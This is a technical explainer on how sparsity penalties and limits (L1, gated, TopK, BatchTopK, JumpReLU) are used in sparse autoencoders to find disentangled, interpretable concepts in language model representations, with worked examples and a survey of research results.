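# Sparsity Penalties for Disentangled and Interpretable Concepts in Text Models

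## Concepts, latents and the idea of disentanglement

Text models, such as language models that predict the next word or classifiers that sort reviews into good and bad, represent text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A single number in such a list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparsity penalty is a term in the training loss, or a hard limit, that allows only a few units to be active for any one text. People add it in the hope that each active unit will then stand for one thing. If that works, they can see which properties of a text the model has picked up, and perhaps change its behaviour by altering one of these units.

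A *concept* is a property of a text that people can name, such as past tense or positive sentiment. Researchers often call it a *factor* when they generate the texts themselves and so know every concept in advance. A *latent* is one learned unit of a representation, a number that the model computes for each text. Many authors use "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because it is uncertain whether latents match concepts.

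### From a sentence to a vector

The sentence *The committee praised the new telescope* is in the past tense and the active voice, its sentiment is positive and its topic is science. Each of these properties can change without changing the others. Replacing *praised* with *praises* changes the tense, replacing it with *mocked* changes the sentiment, replacing *telescope* with *dragon* changes the topic, and rewriting the sentence as *The new telescope was praised by the committee* changes the voice. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generates sentences of this kind. Their training set has 382,459 of them, each labelled for tense, voice, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

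A language model first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector at every layer of the model (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*), and each layer computes new vectors from those of the previous layer. By the later layers, the vector at the last word carries a good deal of information about the whole sentence.

Looking for a single coordinate that is high on past-tense sentences and low on others often fails to find tense, because one coordinate can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

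### Concepts as directions, and superposition

The vector may still encode tense even if no single coordinate represents it. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents concepts as directions in its vector space. The vector h for a text is then a weighted sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ, where wᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is how strongly the text expresses it. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector close to the one for *queen*.

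That evidence is patchier than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all concepts are directions) from a weak one (some are). The days of the week are a clear counterexample to the strong version, because several language models arrange them in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for this type of model, but accepts that a direction is a usable approximation for many concepts. The weak version is hard to refute. Whether a concept appears to be a direction can also depend on how one words it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers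 did poorly at telling black discs from white (62–75%) but reached 99% at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Even if concepts do correspond to directions, a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. A model can store more concepts than a vector has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept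 all five, spread out as a pentagon.

The drawback is interference. Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one arm also picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. If concepts are rare, that value is nearly always zero, and a nonlinear cut-off can remove small leftovers. High-dimensional spaces have far more room than the plane, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the width needed. If a text expresses at most k out of m possible concepts, a width of order k² log m is enough for a plain linear readout of every concept, and a width much below that is not. A readout that can search for the sparsest explanation needs only order k log(m/k). Both widths are manageable only because k is small, since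 any one text expresses a tiny share of the possible concepts.

It is not settled whether superposition explains the mixed neurons of real models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also be mixed without superposition, when features have perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the coordinate axes.

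Work from late 2026 goes further and disputes how mixed the neurons are. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative ranges, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for counting weak activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, Goodfire, found a single dominant role in most neurons of another Qwen model. They also found some truly polysemantic neurons, and grant that the verdict depends on what one counts as a single concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in a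 Llama model adds the word *John* both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results probably weaken the old view that neurons are uninterpretable mixtures of concepts. They help less with reading concepts off a text, since the *John* neuron still fires on two unrelated subjects. They also apply only to neurons, the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, where each number passes through a nonlinear function on its own. The *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer adds to, has no such step. As Elhage and colleagues explain for representations of this kind, one could rotate all the vectors, undo the rotation in the next weights, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason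 to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

### What disentanglement asks for

In the narrow sense, a representation is *disentangled* if each latent responds to only one concept. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) note in *DCI-ES* that no single definition is widely accepted. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) uses the word both for this property and for a set of three properties from a 2018 paper by Eastwood and Williams. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same set, under other names, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*.

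| Demand | Eastwood and colleagues | Ridgeway and Mozer | How a code for the telescope sentences could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per latent | disentanglement | modularity | One latent runs high for past tense and also for passive voice |
| One latent per concept | completeness | compactness | One latent fires on regular past verbs (*praised*), another on irregular ones (*wrote*) |
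| All concepts recoverable | informativeness | explicitness | No combination of latents tells praise from mockery |

The names in the bottom row have slightly different meanings. Informativeness means that the information is present, even if only a powerful decoder can extract it, while explicitness in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense means that a simple classifier can extract it.

A code can preserve all the information about two concepts without disentangling them. For example, tense can be scored as +1 for past and −1 for present, and voice as +1 for passive and −1 for active. If a code's two latents are the sum and the difference of these scores, half the sum of the latents gives the tense and half their difference gives the voice. But each latent depends equally on both concepts. Eastwood and colleagues use a similar linear mixture to show that a code can allow perfect recovery and still get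 the worst possible score for disentanglement.

One concept per latent and one latent per concept are more closely related. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, observes that if a code represents every concept and has exactly as many latents as concepts, then one concept per latent implies one latent per concept. This implication fails when a code has spare latents, as codes fitted to language models do by the thousand, because several latents can then share a concept while each represents only that concept.

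Ridgeway and Mozer argue that spreading a concept across several latents should not count as a fault. For example, the angle of an object in a picture fits naturally in two latents, its sine and its cosine, which place 359 degrees next to 1 degree. A single latent would place them far apart. The days of the week look like the same case in text. The argument is weaker for a two-way concept such as tense, and anyone who wants to find or remove the concept will care how many latents hold it.

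*Interpretable* is a separate property, meaning that a person can describe when the latent fires. A latent that fires only on past-tense sentences is easy to describe, but it may not carry all of the model's information about tense. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents in their sparse codes were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, yet a classifier generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. The past-tense latent may therefore be one of ten or so, and a person who switches it off to remove the past tense could leave most of the tense information in place. An interpretable latent can also mix concepts, as when it fires only on passive sentences with positive sentiment. Conversely, a latent might track exactly one regularity in the data that nobody has a word for yet.

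### Sparse codes, from images to text

A sparse code describes each input with a few active latents out of many. Bricken and colleagues approximate a vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant offset, the dᵢ are learned directions and the fᵢ are the latents, nearly all of them zero for any given x. The set of directions, called the *dictionary*, is usually larger than the number of coordinates in x. Many different sums could therefore produce the same vector, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them. Sparsity can be measured by the number of non-zero latents (L0) or by the sum of their absolute values (L1).

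The idea became famous in vision research. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted a sparse code to small patches of nature photographs, using a penalty on activity. The learned directions looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex, even though nothing in the method specified edges. Researchers hope to find directions for concepts such as past tense or sarcasm in text models the same way.

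Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors during the 2010s. For large language models, Shu and colleagues date the main steps from 2022, when groups at OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to explain individual neurons. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to reconstruct a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, followed in late 2023. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. By 2024, Anthropic had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had scaled it to GPT-4. OpenAI reported a latent in GPT-4 for the idea that humans have flaws.

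An alternative to fitting a second network is to make the language model itself sparse. Bricken and colleagues tried this, down to a single active neuron at a time, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain the result with a small example. Suppose four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts each predict a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so the model does better by mixing concepts even without superposition. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct vectors has a different loss, which does not reward mixing in this way. However, the second network may not provide a sparser basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found feed-forward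 neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

### Concepts found and concepts given

Sparse autoencoders are one of several methods that discover concepts without labels. They produce thousands of anonymous latents, and someone then has to work out what each one represents. In *concept bottleneck models*, by contrast, people choose the concepts and supply the labels. The model learns to predict those concepts from the text and makes its final decision from the predictions alone. For example, a bottleneck model for book reviews might first estimate sentiment, topic and tone, then compute the star rating from those three estimates. Some of these models also use sparsity penalties, often to limit the number of concepts behind each decision.

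Labels help a great deal when the important concepts are already known. Mueller and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with *probes*, small supervised classifiers that read a concept from a model's vectors. The probes matched the known concepts much better, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. But labels can't help find a concept that nobody thought to list. They also don't guarantee that a latent represents only the concept it is named after. For example, a latent that has learned to predict "sentiment" may also carry information about the topic, a problem known as *leakage*.

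For both families, the first question is whether sparsity produces one concept per latent. The definition of a sparse code doesn't mention concepts, and a sparsity penalty can easily favour a code that mixes them. In the sum-and-difference code for tense and voice, every sentence has exactly one non-zero latent (a past passive sentence gives 2 and 0). The clean code, with one latent for each concept, always has two, so a penalty on the number of active latents would choose the mixed code. The preference reverses when concepts are usually absent from a sentence, as telescopes are but tense is not. If two unrelated concepts are scored 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and each occurs in one sentence in a hundred, the clean code needs about half as many active latents on average, because a concept that appears alone activates both latents in the mixed code but only one in the clean code.

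Disentanglement can be checked directly on generated sentences, because the concepts used to generate them are known. No such list of concepts exists for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how well a short description predicts when a latent activates. These measures can be badly misleading. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such measures.

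## How a penalty or a limit makes a code sparse

To fit a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model over a large body of text and save the vector that one layer computes at each token. The autoencoder trains only on these vectors, and the language model stays unchanged. Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion vectors for a very small language model, because more data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

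### From a vector to a code and back

The *encoder* turns a vector x into a code z with one entry per latent:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

For each latent, the encoder subtracts a constant offset b from x, takes a weighted sum of the resulting coordinates, and adds a constant that belongs to that latent. If the outcome is negative, ReLU (the rectified linear unit) replaces it with zero. ReLU is the *activation function* here, and the number that enters it is the latent's *pre-activation*. The *decoder* then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ:

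x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to lower the average of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much each unit of activity costs.

Without the penalty, nothing would push the latents to match concepts. An autoencoder with twice as many latents as x has coordinates could give every coordinate two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly, but its code would be a copy of the input. Even a sparse and accurate code may not match concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could hold one direction for every possible vector. Each code would then be perfectly accurate with a single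 active latent, but the codes would reveal no structure.

The encoder only approximates the best code. Finding the sparsest sum of directions that gives a particular vector is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms that search more thoroughly, but preferred the one-step encoder. It takes little enough computation to run on billions of vectors, and they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover concepts that the language model itself can't extract from the vector. They also let the encoder weights differ from the dictionary directions. Three of their latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had similar dictionary directions, but their encoder weights pointed further apart, which made each latent less likely to activate by mistake when another of the three should.

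### What the L1 penalty does to one latent

Suppose the dictionary has a single direction of length 1, and x lies a distance a along it, with a positive. The best value of the latent z minimises (a − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. When a is smaller than λ/2, the best z is zero, so in general z = max(a − λ/2, 0). The table compares this rule with those for two other penalties.

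| Penalty | Best z | Input of 1.0 | Input of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: 0.4 × \|z\| | a − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative | 0.8 | 0 |
| Squared: 0.4 × z² | a / 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| L0: 0.04 for any non-zero z | a if a is above 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The squared penalty never produces a zero, because its slope shrinks to zero as z does. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ however small z becomes, so it can remove weak activity completely. The L0 penalty would be ideal, because it removes the weak input and leaves the strong one unchanged. But the number of active latents doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so L0 provides no useful gradient for training. L1 is a compromise with a usable gradient.

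This compromise causes *shrinkage*, in which an input of 1.0 comes back as 0.8. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by finding the scaling factor that would bring an autoencoder's reconstructions closest to the originals. With an L1 penalty, the reconstructions were systematically too small, and the bias grew with λ. Gao and colleagues also tested for shrinkage by recording which latents were active, freezing the dictionary, and searching for better values of those latents. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the values tended to rise.

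Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether rescaling the latents after training could fix an L1 autoencoder. On a one-layer model, they froze all the autoencoder's directions and fitted a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but reconstruction improved only a little compared with an autoencoder trained by their own method. Most of the harm from L1 therefore seems to be in the directions learned in training, which people hope to read as concepts.

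The L1 penalty can also fall without the code becoming any sparser. Shrinking a latent from 0.8 to 0.08 while stretching its direction from length 1 to length 10 leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, but with λ = 0.4, it cuts the penalty from 0.32 to 0.032. Training would continue this rescaling indefinitely. Bricken and colleagues prevented it by holding every direction at length 1. Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic later put the length into the penalty instead, as λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …), so that shrinking a latent and stretching its direction by the same factor doesn't change the penalty.

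### Separating whether from how much

In 2024 several groups replaced the plain ReLU encoder with designs that separate whether a latent is active from how active it is.

| Design | A latent is active when | Sparsity term in the loss | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its pre-activation is positive | L1 | varies |
| Gated | its gate value is positive | L1, on the gate values only | varies |
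| TopK | its pre-activation is among the k largest for that token | none | k |
| BatchTopK | its pre-activation is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens | none | varies, with an average of k |
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation exceeds the latent's own threshold | L0 | varies |

In all four newer designs, a tiny change in the input can make a latent jump from zero to a sizeable value. This jump has no useful gradient, so each design needs a way to train despite it.

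The *gated* encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value and a magnitude. Both use the same weighted sum of coordinates, with different scales and offsets. The latent equals the magnitude if the gate value is positive, and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies to positive gate values, so it no longer pushes the magnitude down. Since the on/off switch passes no gradient back to the gate, the loss has a third term, which measures how well the positive gate values alone would reconstruct x. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder and adds about 50% to the computation in each training step. When the researchers unfroze the copy, the shrunken gate values could influence the dictionary, and the results got worse.

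Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their *TopK* encoder, which follows a 2013 design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is only the reconstruction error. The gradient passes through the k selected latents as though the selection were fixed, and the other latents receive no gradient from that token. The loss has no term that pushes the selected values towards zero, and their test for shrinkage found no upward bias in the corrected values.

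TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, which matters because that number affects whether latents mix concepts. With a penalty, researchers have to find the right λ by trial and error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gated autoencoders tuned towards 64 active latents ended up with between about 46 and 71.

However, the limit is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. TopK autoencoders can also overfit to their k. When Gao and colleagues let many more latents through after training, reconstruction became substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss with four times as many active latents, weighted one eighth as much, solved this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

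*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch rather than to each token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens. The first has pre-activations of 5, 1 and 0.5, and the second has 4, 3 and 2. TopK keeps 5 and 1 for the first token and 4 and 3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers overall, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three. In the paper's experiments, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. The marker that opens each text, whose vector holds little information, used very few.

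A token's code shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to one fixed threshold for all latents. They estimate it by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches.

*JumpReLU* units use thresholds from the start, with a separate one for each latent. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these thresholds with an actual L0 penalty. Moving a threshold slightly almost never changes the loss on a single token, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, because a higher threshold switches the latent off on a few more of them. They estimated this average effect from the tokens whose pre-activations fell within a narrow window around the threshold, comparing the extra reconstruction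 error from switching the latent off with the penalty λ that this would remove. The threshold settles where the two are equal on average. All the other weights train on reconstruction alone, as they do in TopK.

JumpReLU thus lets the number of active latents vary without shrinking their activations, but it again requires a search for λ. Both JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders do. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but there are fewer than 80 of them in a dictionary of about 131,000.

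A limit works much like a penalty. *Priors in Time* (2025) analyses TopK and BatchTopK as penalties whose strength adjusts until the limit holds. TopK has a separate penalty strength for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. With JumpReLU, the researcher fixes the strength and accepts whatever number of active latents results. Using the same strength for all tokens seems more sensible for text, since tokens differ in how much there is to describe. Gao and colleagues wrote that they would ideally limit the average number of active latents rather than the number for every token.

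### Latents that never fire

Some latents stop firing during training and never start again. A ReLU latent receives no gradient if its pre-activation is negative on every token, and neither does a TopK latent that is never among the k largest. Such latents, which researchers call *dead*, use memory and computation but represent nothing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and up to 90% of their latents died when they took no countermeasures.

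Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents four times during training. They pointed each dead latent's direction at a vector that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They also set the restarted latent's encoder weights to a fifth of the usual size, so that it would fire only faintly at first and not disrupt the others. In their main dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 still ended up dead. Another 292 fired on less than one token in a million, and almost none of them were interpretable.

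Gao and colleagues used an *auxiliary loss* instead. They reconstructed the autoencoder's error, x − x̂, from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. They then added the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, usually with a weight of 1/32. The resulting gradient moves dead latents towards whatever the dictionary is missing, and the method adds about 10% more computation. Initializing each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction also helped. With both measures, only 7% of the latents died in a dictionary of 16 million.

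### Other meanings of sparse

All of these methods limit how many latents are active for one token, but not how many tokens activate one latent. With 64 of 131,072 latents active per token, the average latent fires on one token in 2,048. Even with that average, some latents may never fire while others fire on every token, and a latent that always fires can hardly represent a concept that is usually absent.

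Activation-rate penalties directly target how often each unit is active. For units with values between 0 and 1, a classic version compares a unit's average activity r with a target ρ, such as 0.05, by adding ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r)) to the loss. This term is zero when r equals ρ and grows as r moves away in either direction, so it penalizes both dead and overactive units. Shu and colleagues describe a stricter method for language models, the *Feature Choice* autoencoder, which makes every latent active on the same number of tokens. This prevents dead latents but fits language badly. Past tense, for example, is far more common than Hebrew script, so latents for the two should be active at very different rates.

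A model's weights can also be sparse. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers*, language models in which nearly all the weights connecting units are zero. This makes it easier to trace how one unit affects another, but it doesn't by itself limit how many units a text activates.

Counting active latents also treats a value of 0.001 the same as a value of 10. The *Hoyer measure*, which Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004, takes relative sizes into account. For a code with n entries it is

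(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. The result is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. For the code (3, 4, 0, 0), L1 is 7 and L2 is 5, so the measure is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. The code (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has no zeros at all, yet it scores 0.97, because one entry dominates. Multiplying a whole code by ten leaves the score unchanged, whereas the L1 penalty would rise tenfold.

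The Hoyer score depends on the length of the code, so comparing dictionaries of different sizes by it is misleading. The values 3 and 4 score 0.03 alone, 0.6 with two zeros added and 0.96 in a code of 100 entries. The related quantity (L1/L2)² is roughly the number of entries that matter, and adding zeros doesn't change it. For the values 3 and 4, it is about 1.96. Gao and colleagues used it, as a share of the total, to measure how widely the effects of switching off a latent spread over a small model's next-word scores. The share was 10–14% for latents and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

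### The first results on language models

Two papers brought sparse autoencoders to wide attention in the autumn of 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), studied a small model, Pythia, and used another language model to describe and score the latents. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and had a person score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale ran up to 14, and the scorer rated weak and strong activity separately. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means the scorer couldn't form a guess about a typical neuron.

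One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share is 98% when the latent is highly active and 25% when it is least active. No single neuron picked out Arabic script as this latent did. Across the dictionary, weak activity was harder to interpret, which is another argument for designs with a threshold.

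The human scores warrant some caution because the scorer was one of the paper's authors and judged only 162 latents and neurons. The automated scores warrant more, because when Bricken and colleagues fitted a dictionary to a copy of the model with shuffled weights, that dictionary's median automated score was higher than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents each fired on one particular token, which makes them trivial to describe. The human scorer, however, rated the real model's latents higher than the shuffled model's.

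The 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were much larger. Adly Templeton and colleagues gave the Claude dictionary 34 million latents, but only about 12 million still activated after training. One activated strongly on sycophantic praise such as "a generous and gracious man". Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4's vectors from 40 billion tokens. They found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages, and others for technical subjects such as rings in algebra. But they reported that a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well.

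How much of a model these dictionaries capture depends heavily on the measure used. Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer's output with the reconstruction and kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. By a similar measure, the GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%. That score overstates how complete the dictionary is, because the baseline is a model with the whole vector set to zero, which predicts text very badly. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare GPT-4 with models trained using less computing power. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

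### What researchers use in 2026

TopK and BatchTopK are the usual choices for new autoencoders, judging by papers from 2026. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies it to eight language models, with ReLU, gated and JumpReLU versions for comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses plain TopK with 64 active latents, and still restarts dead ones every 2,000 steps. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK instead of an L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage. JumpReLU is still used in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and in the fixed threshold that BatchTopK applies after training. ReLU with an L1 penalty is mostly used as a baseline.

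Researchers are still changing the selection step. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces it with *sparsemax*, a function that produces exact zeros. The number of active latents then depends on the input, so there is no k to set. Matryoshka autoencoders instead change the dictionary, nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which works on image models, brings back the penalty by adding sparsity terms to the loss. These terms act on the latents before TopK selects among them.

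## Why sparsity can separate concepts, and when it cannot

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its input does not push its latents to line up with concepts. For example, it could store the sum of tense and voice in one latent and their difference in another, instead of giving each concept its own latent. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and latents may be negative, this amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The decoder can undo the rotation, so reconstruction is as good as with one latent per concept. The same is true for any other angle, and for any mixture that the decoder can invert.

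Adding the direction of a mixed latent to a model's vectors can change every concept in the mixture at once, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Training a linear classifier on the latents doesn't remove the ambiguity, because without a sparsity limit the trained classifier makes the same predictions from mixed latents as from clean ones. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*.

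Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that requiring latents to be statistically independent of each other is not enough, in general, to find the right axes. If independent, continuously varying concepts generate the data, then infinitely many other sets of independent concepts with the same distribution could have generated exactly the same data. Each concept in these other sets depends on all of the original ones. Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish the sets, so a method that separates the concepts in one set must mix those in another.

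If two independent concepts each have values that follow a standard bell curve, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud that looks the same however one rotates it. For other distributions, one can stretch each concept's values into a bell curve, rotate the cloud, and undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods that push latents towards independence. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

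They conclude that a method needs restrictions on both the model and the data, and that these restrictions have to fit, not that the task is hopeless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one of each. Its linear decoder rules out the stretching, and its penalty suits data in which most concepts are absent. Two rare concepts plotted against each other form a cross, with most points in the middle and nearly all the rest along the two axes. A cross looks different when rotated, unlike a round cloud.

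### Two concepts and two sets of axes

A calculation with two concepts shows when the L1 penalty favours the true axes. The concepts have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when active. Exactly one is active with probability q₁, and both are active with probability q₂.

| Active concepts | Probability | L1 on the true axes | L1 on axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one | q₁ | 1 | √2 |
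| both | q₂ | 2 | √2 |

Axes turned by 45° split a single concept into two parts of 1/√2 each, which raises its L1 from 1 to √2. When both concepts are present, their sum falls exactly on one of the turned axes, which lowers the L1 from 2 to √2. If q₁ is the probability that exactly one concept is present and q₂ the probability that both are, the expected L1 is q₁ + 2q₂ on the true axes and √2(q₁ + q₂) on the turned ones. With q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.05, the true axes have the lower penalty, 0.30 against 0.35. With the two probabilities swapped, the turned axes have the lower penalty, 0.35 against 0.45. An SAE whose latents can't be negative would need two latents for the difference axis, one per sign, but the expected L1 would be the same.

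L1 is lower on the mixed axes when more than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the texts with either concept contain both. Concepts that occur independently stay below that threshold unless each is present in more than about 59% of texts. The penalty can therefore separate related concepts if they occur apart often enough.

A sparsity penalty might fail to separate many concepts in text because they occur together too often. For example, if legal subject matter and formal style mostly appear together, a penalized autoencoder may learn one latent for formal legal prose and another for the difference between subject and style. The first latent would look like a good concept to anyone reading the texts that activate it most.

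Spare latents in the dictionary make the problem worse. Suppose the autoencoder keeps the two true directions and adds a third latent for the pair, pointing halfway between them. The L1 norm is still 1 for a single concept but falls from 2 to √2 for the pair. In the favourable case above, the expected L1 drops from 0.30 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy. The penalty therefore favours a separate latent for a pair of concepts even when the pair is fairly uncommon, as long as the dictionary has room for it.

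### A guarantee from pairs of texts

A method is *identifiable* if it provably recovers the true concepts, up to their order and scale, given enough data and stated assumptions. Lachapelle and colleagues proved such a result for models that learn many labelled tasks from one shared representation, assuming that each task depends on only a few concepts. If every task's linear predictor can fit its labels perfectly using only as many latents as there are relevant concepts, the latents must match the concepts. The predictors' weights are sparse, but a single text can still activate every latent. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and the researchers checked it on images of simple 3D shapes. An earlier paper led by Lachapelle applied sparsity to changes in the concepts, with only a few changing at a time.

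Joshi and colleagues adapted the argument to language models by replacing tasks with pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase expresses five concepts, but only three of them differ. A *Sparse Shift Autoencoder* takes the difference between the two texts' vectors (from the last token at the model's final layer) and reconstructs it from a few latents, without labels for which concepts changed. The encoder and decoder are both linear apart from constant offsets, with no ReLU. Training minimizes reconstruction error under a hard limit on the average number of nonzero latents (L0).

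The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Each vector is a weighted sum of concept directions. |
| Distinct directions | No varying concept's direction is a weighted sum of the others'. There can be no more varying concepts than dimensions. |
| Full range | The observed changes span the whole space of varying concepts. |
| Separate changes | For any one concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, between them, change all the others. |
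| Continuous sizes | The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that a weighted sum of them is almost never exactly zero. |

The number of latents must also equal the number of varying concepts, and the limit must equal the true average number of changes per pair.

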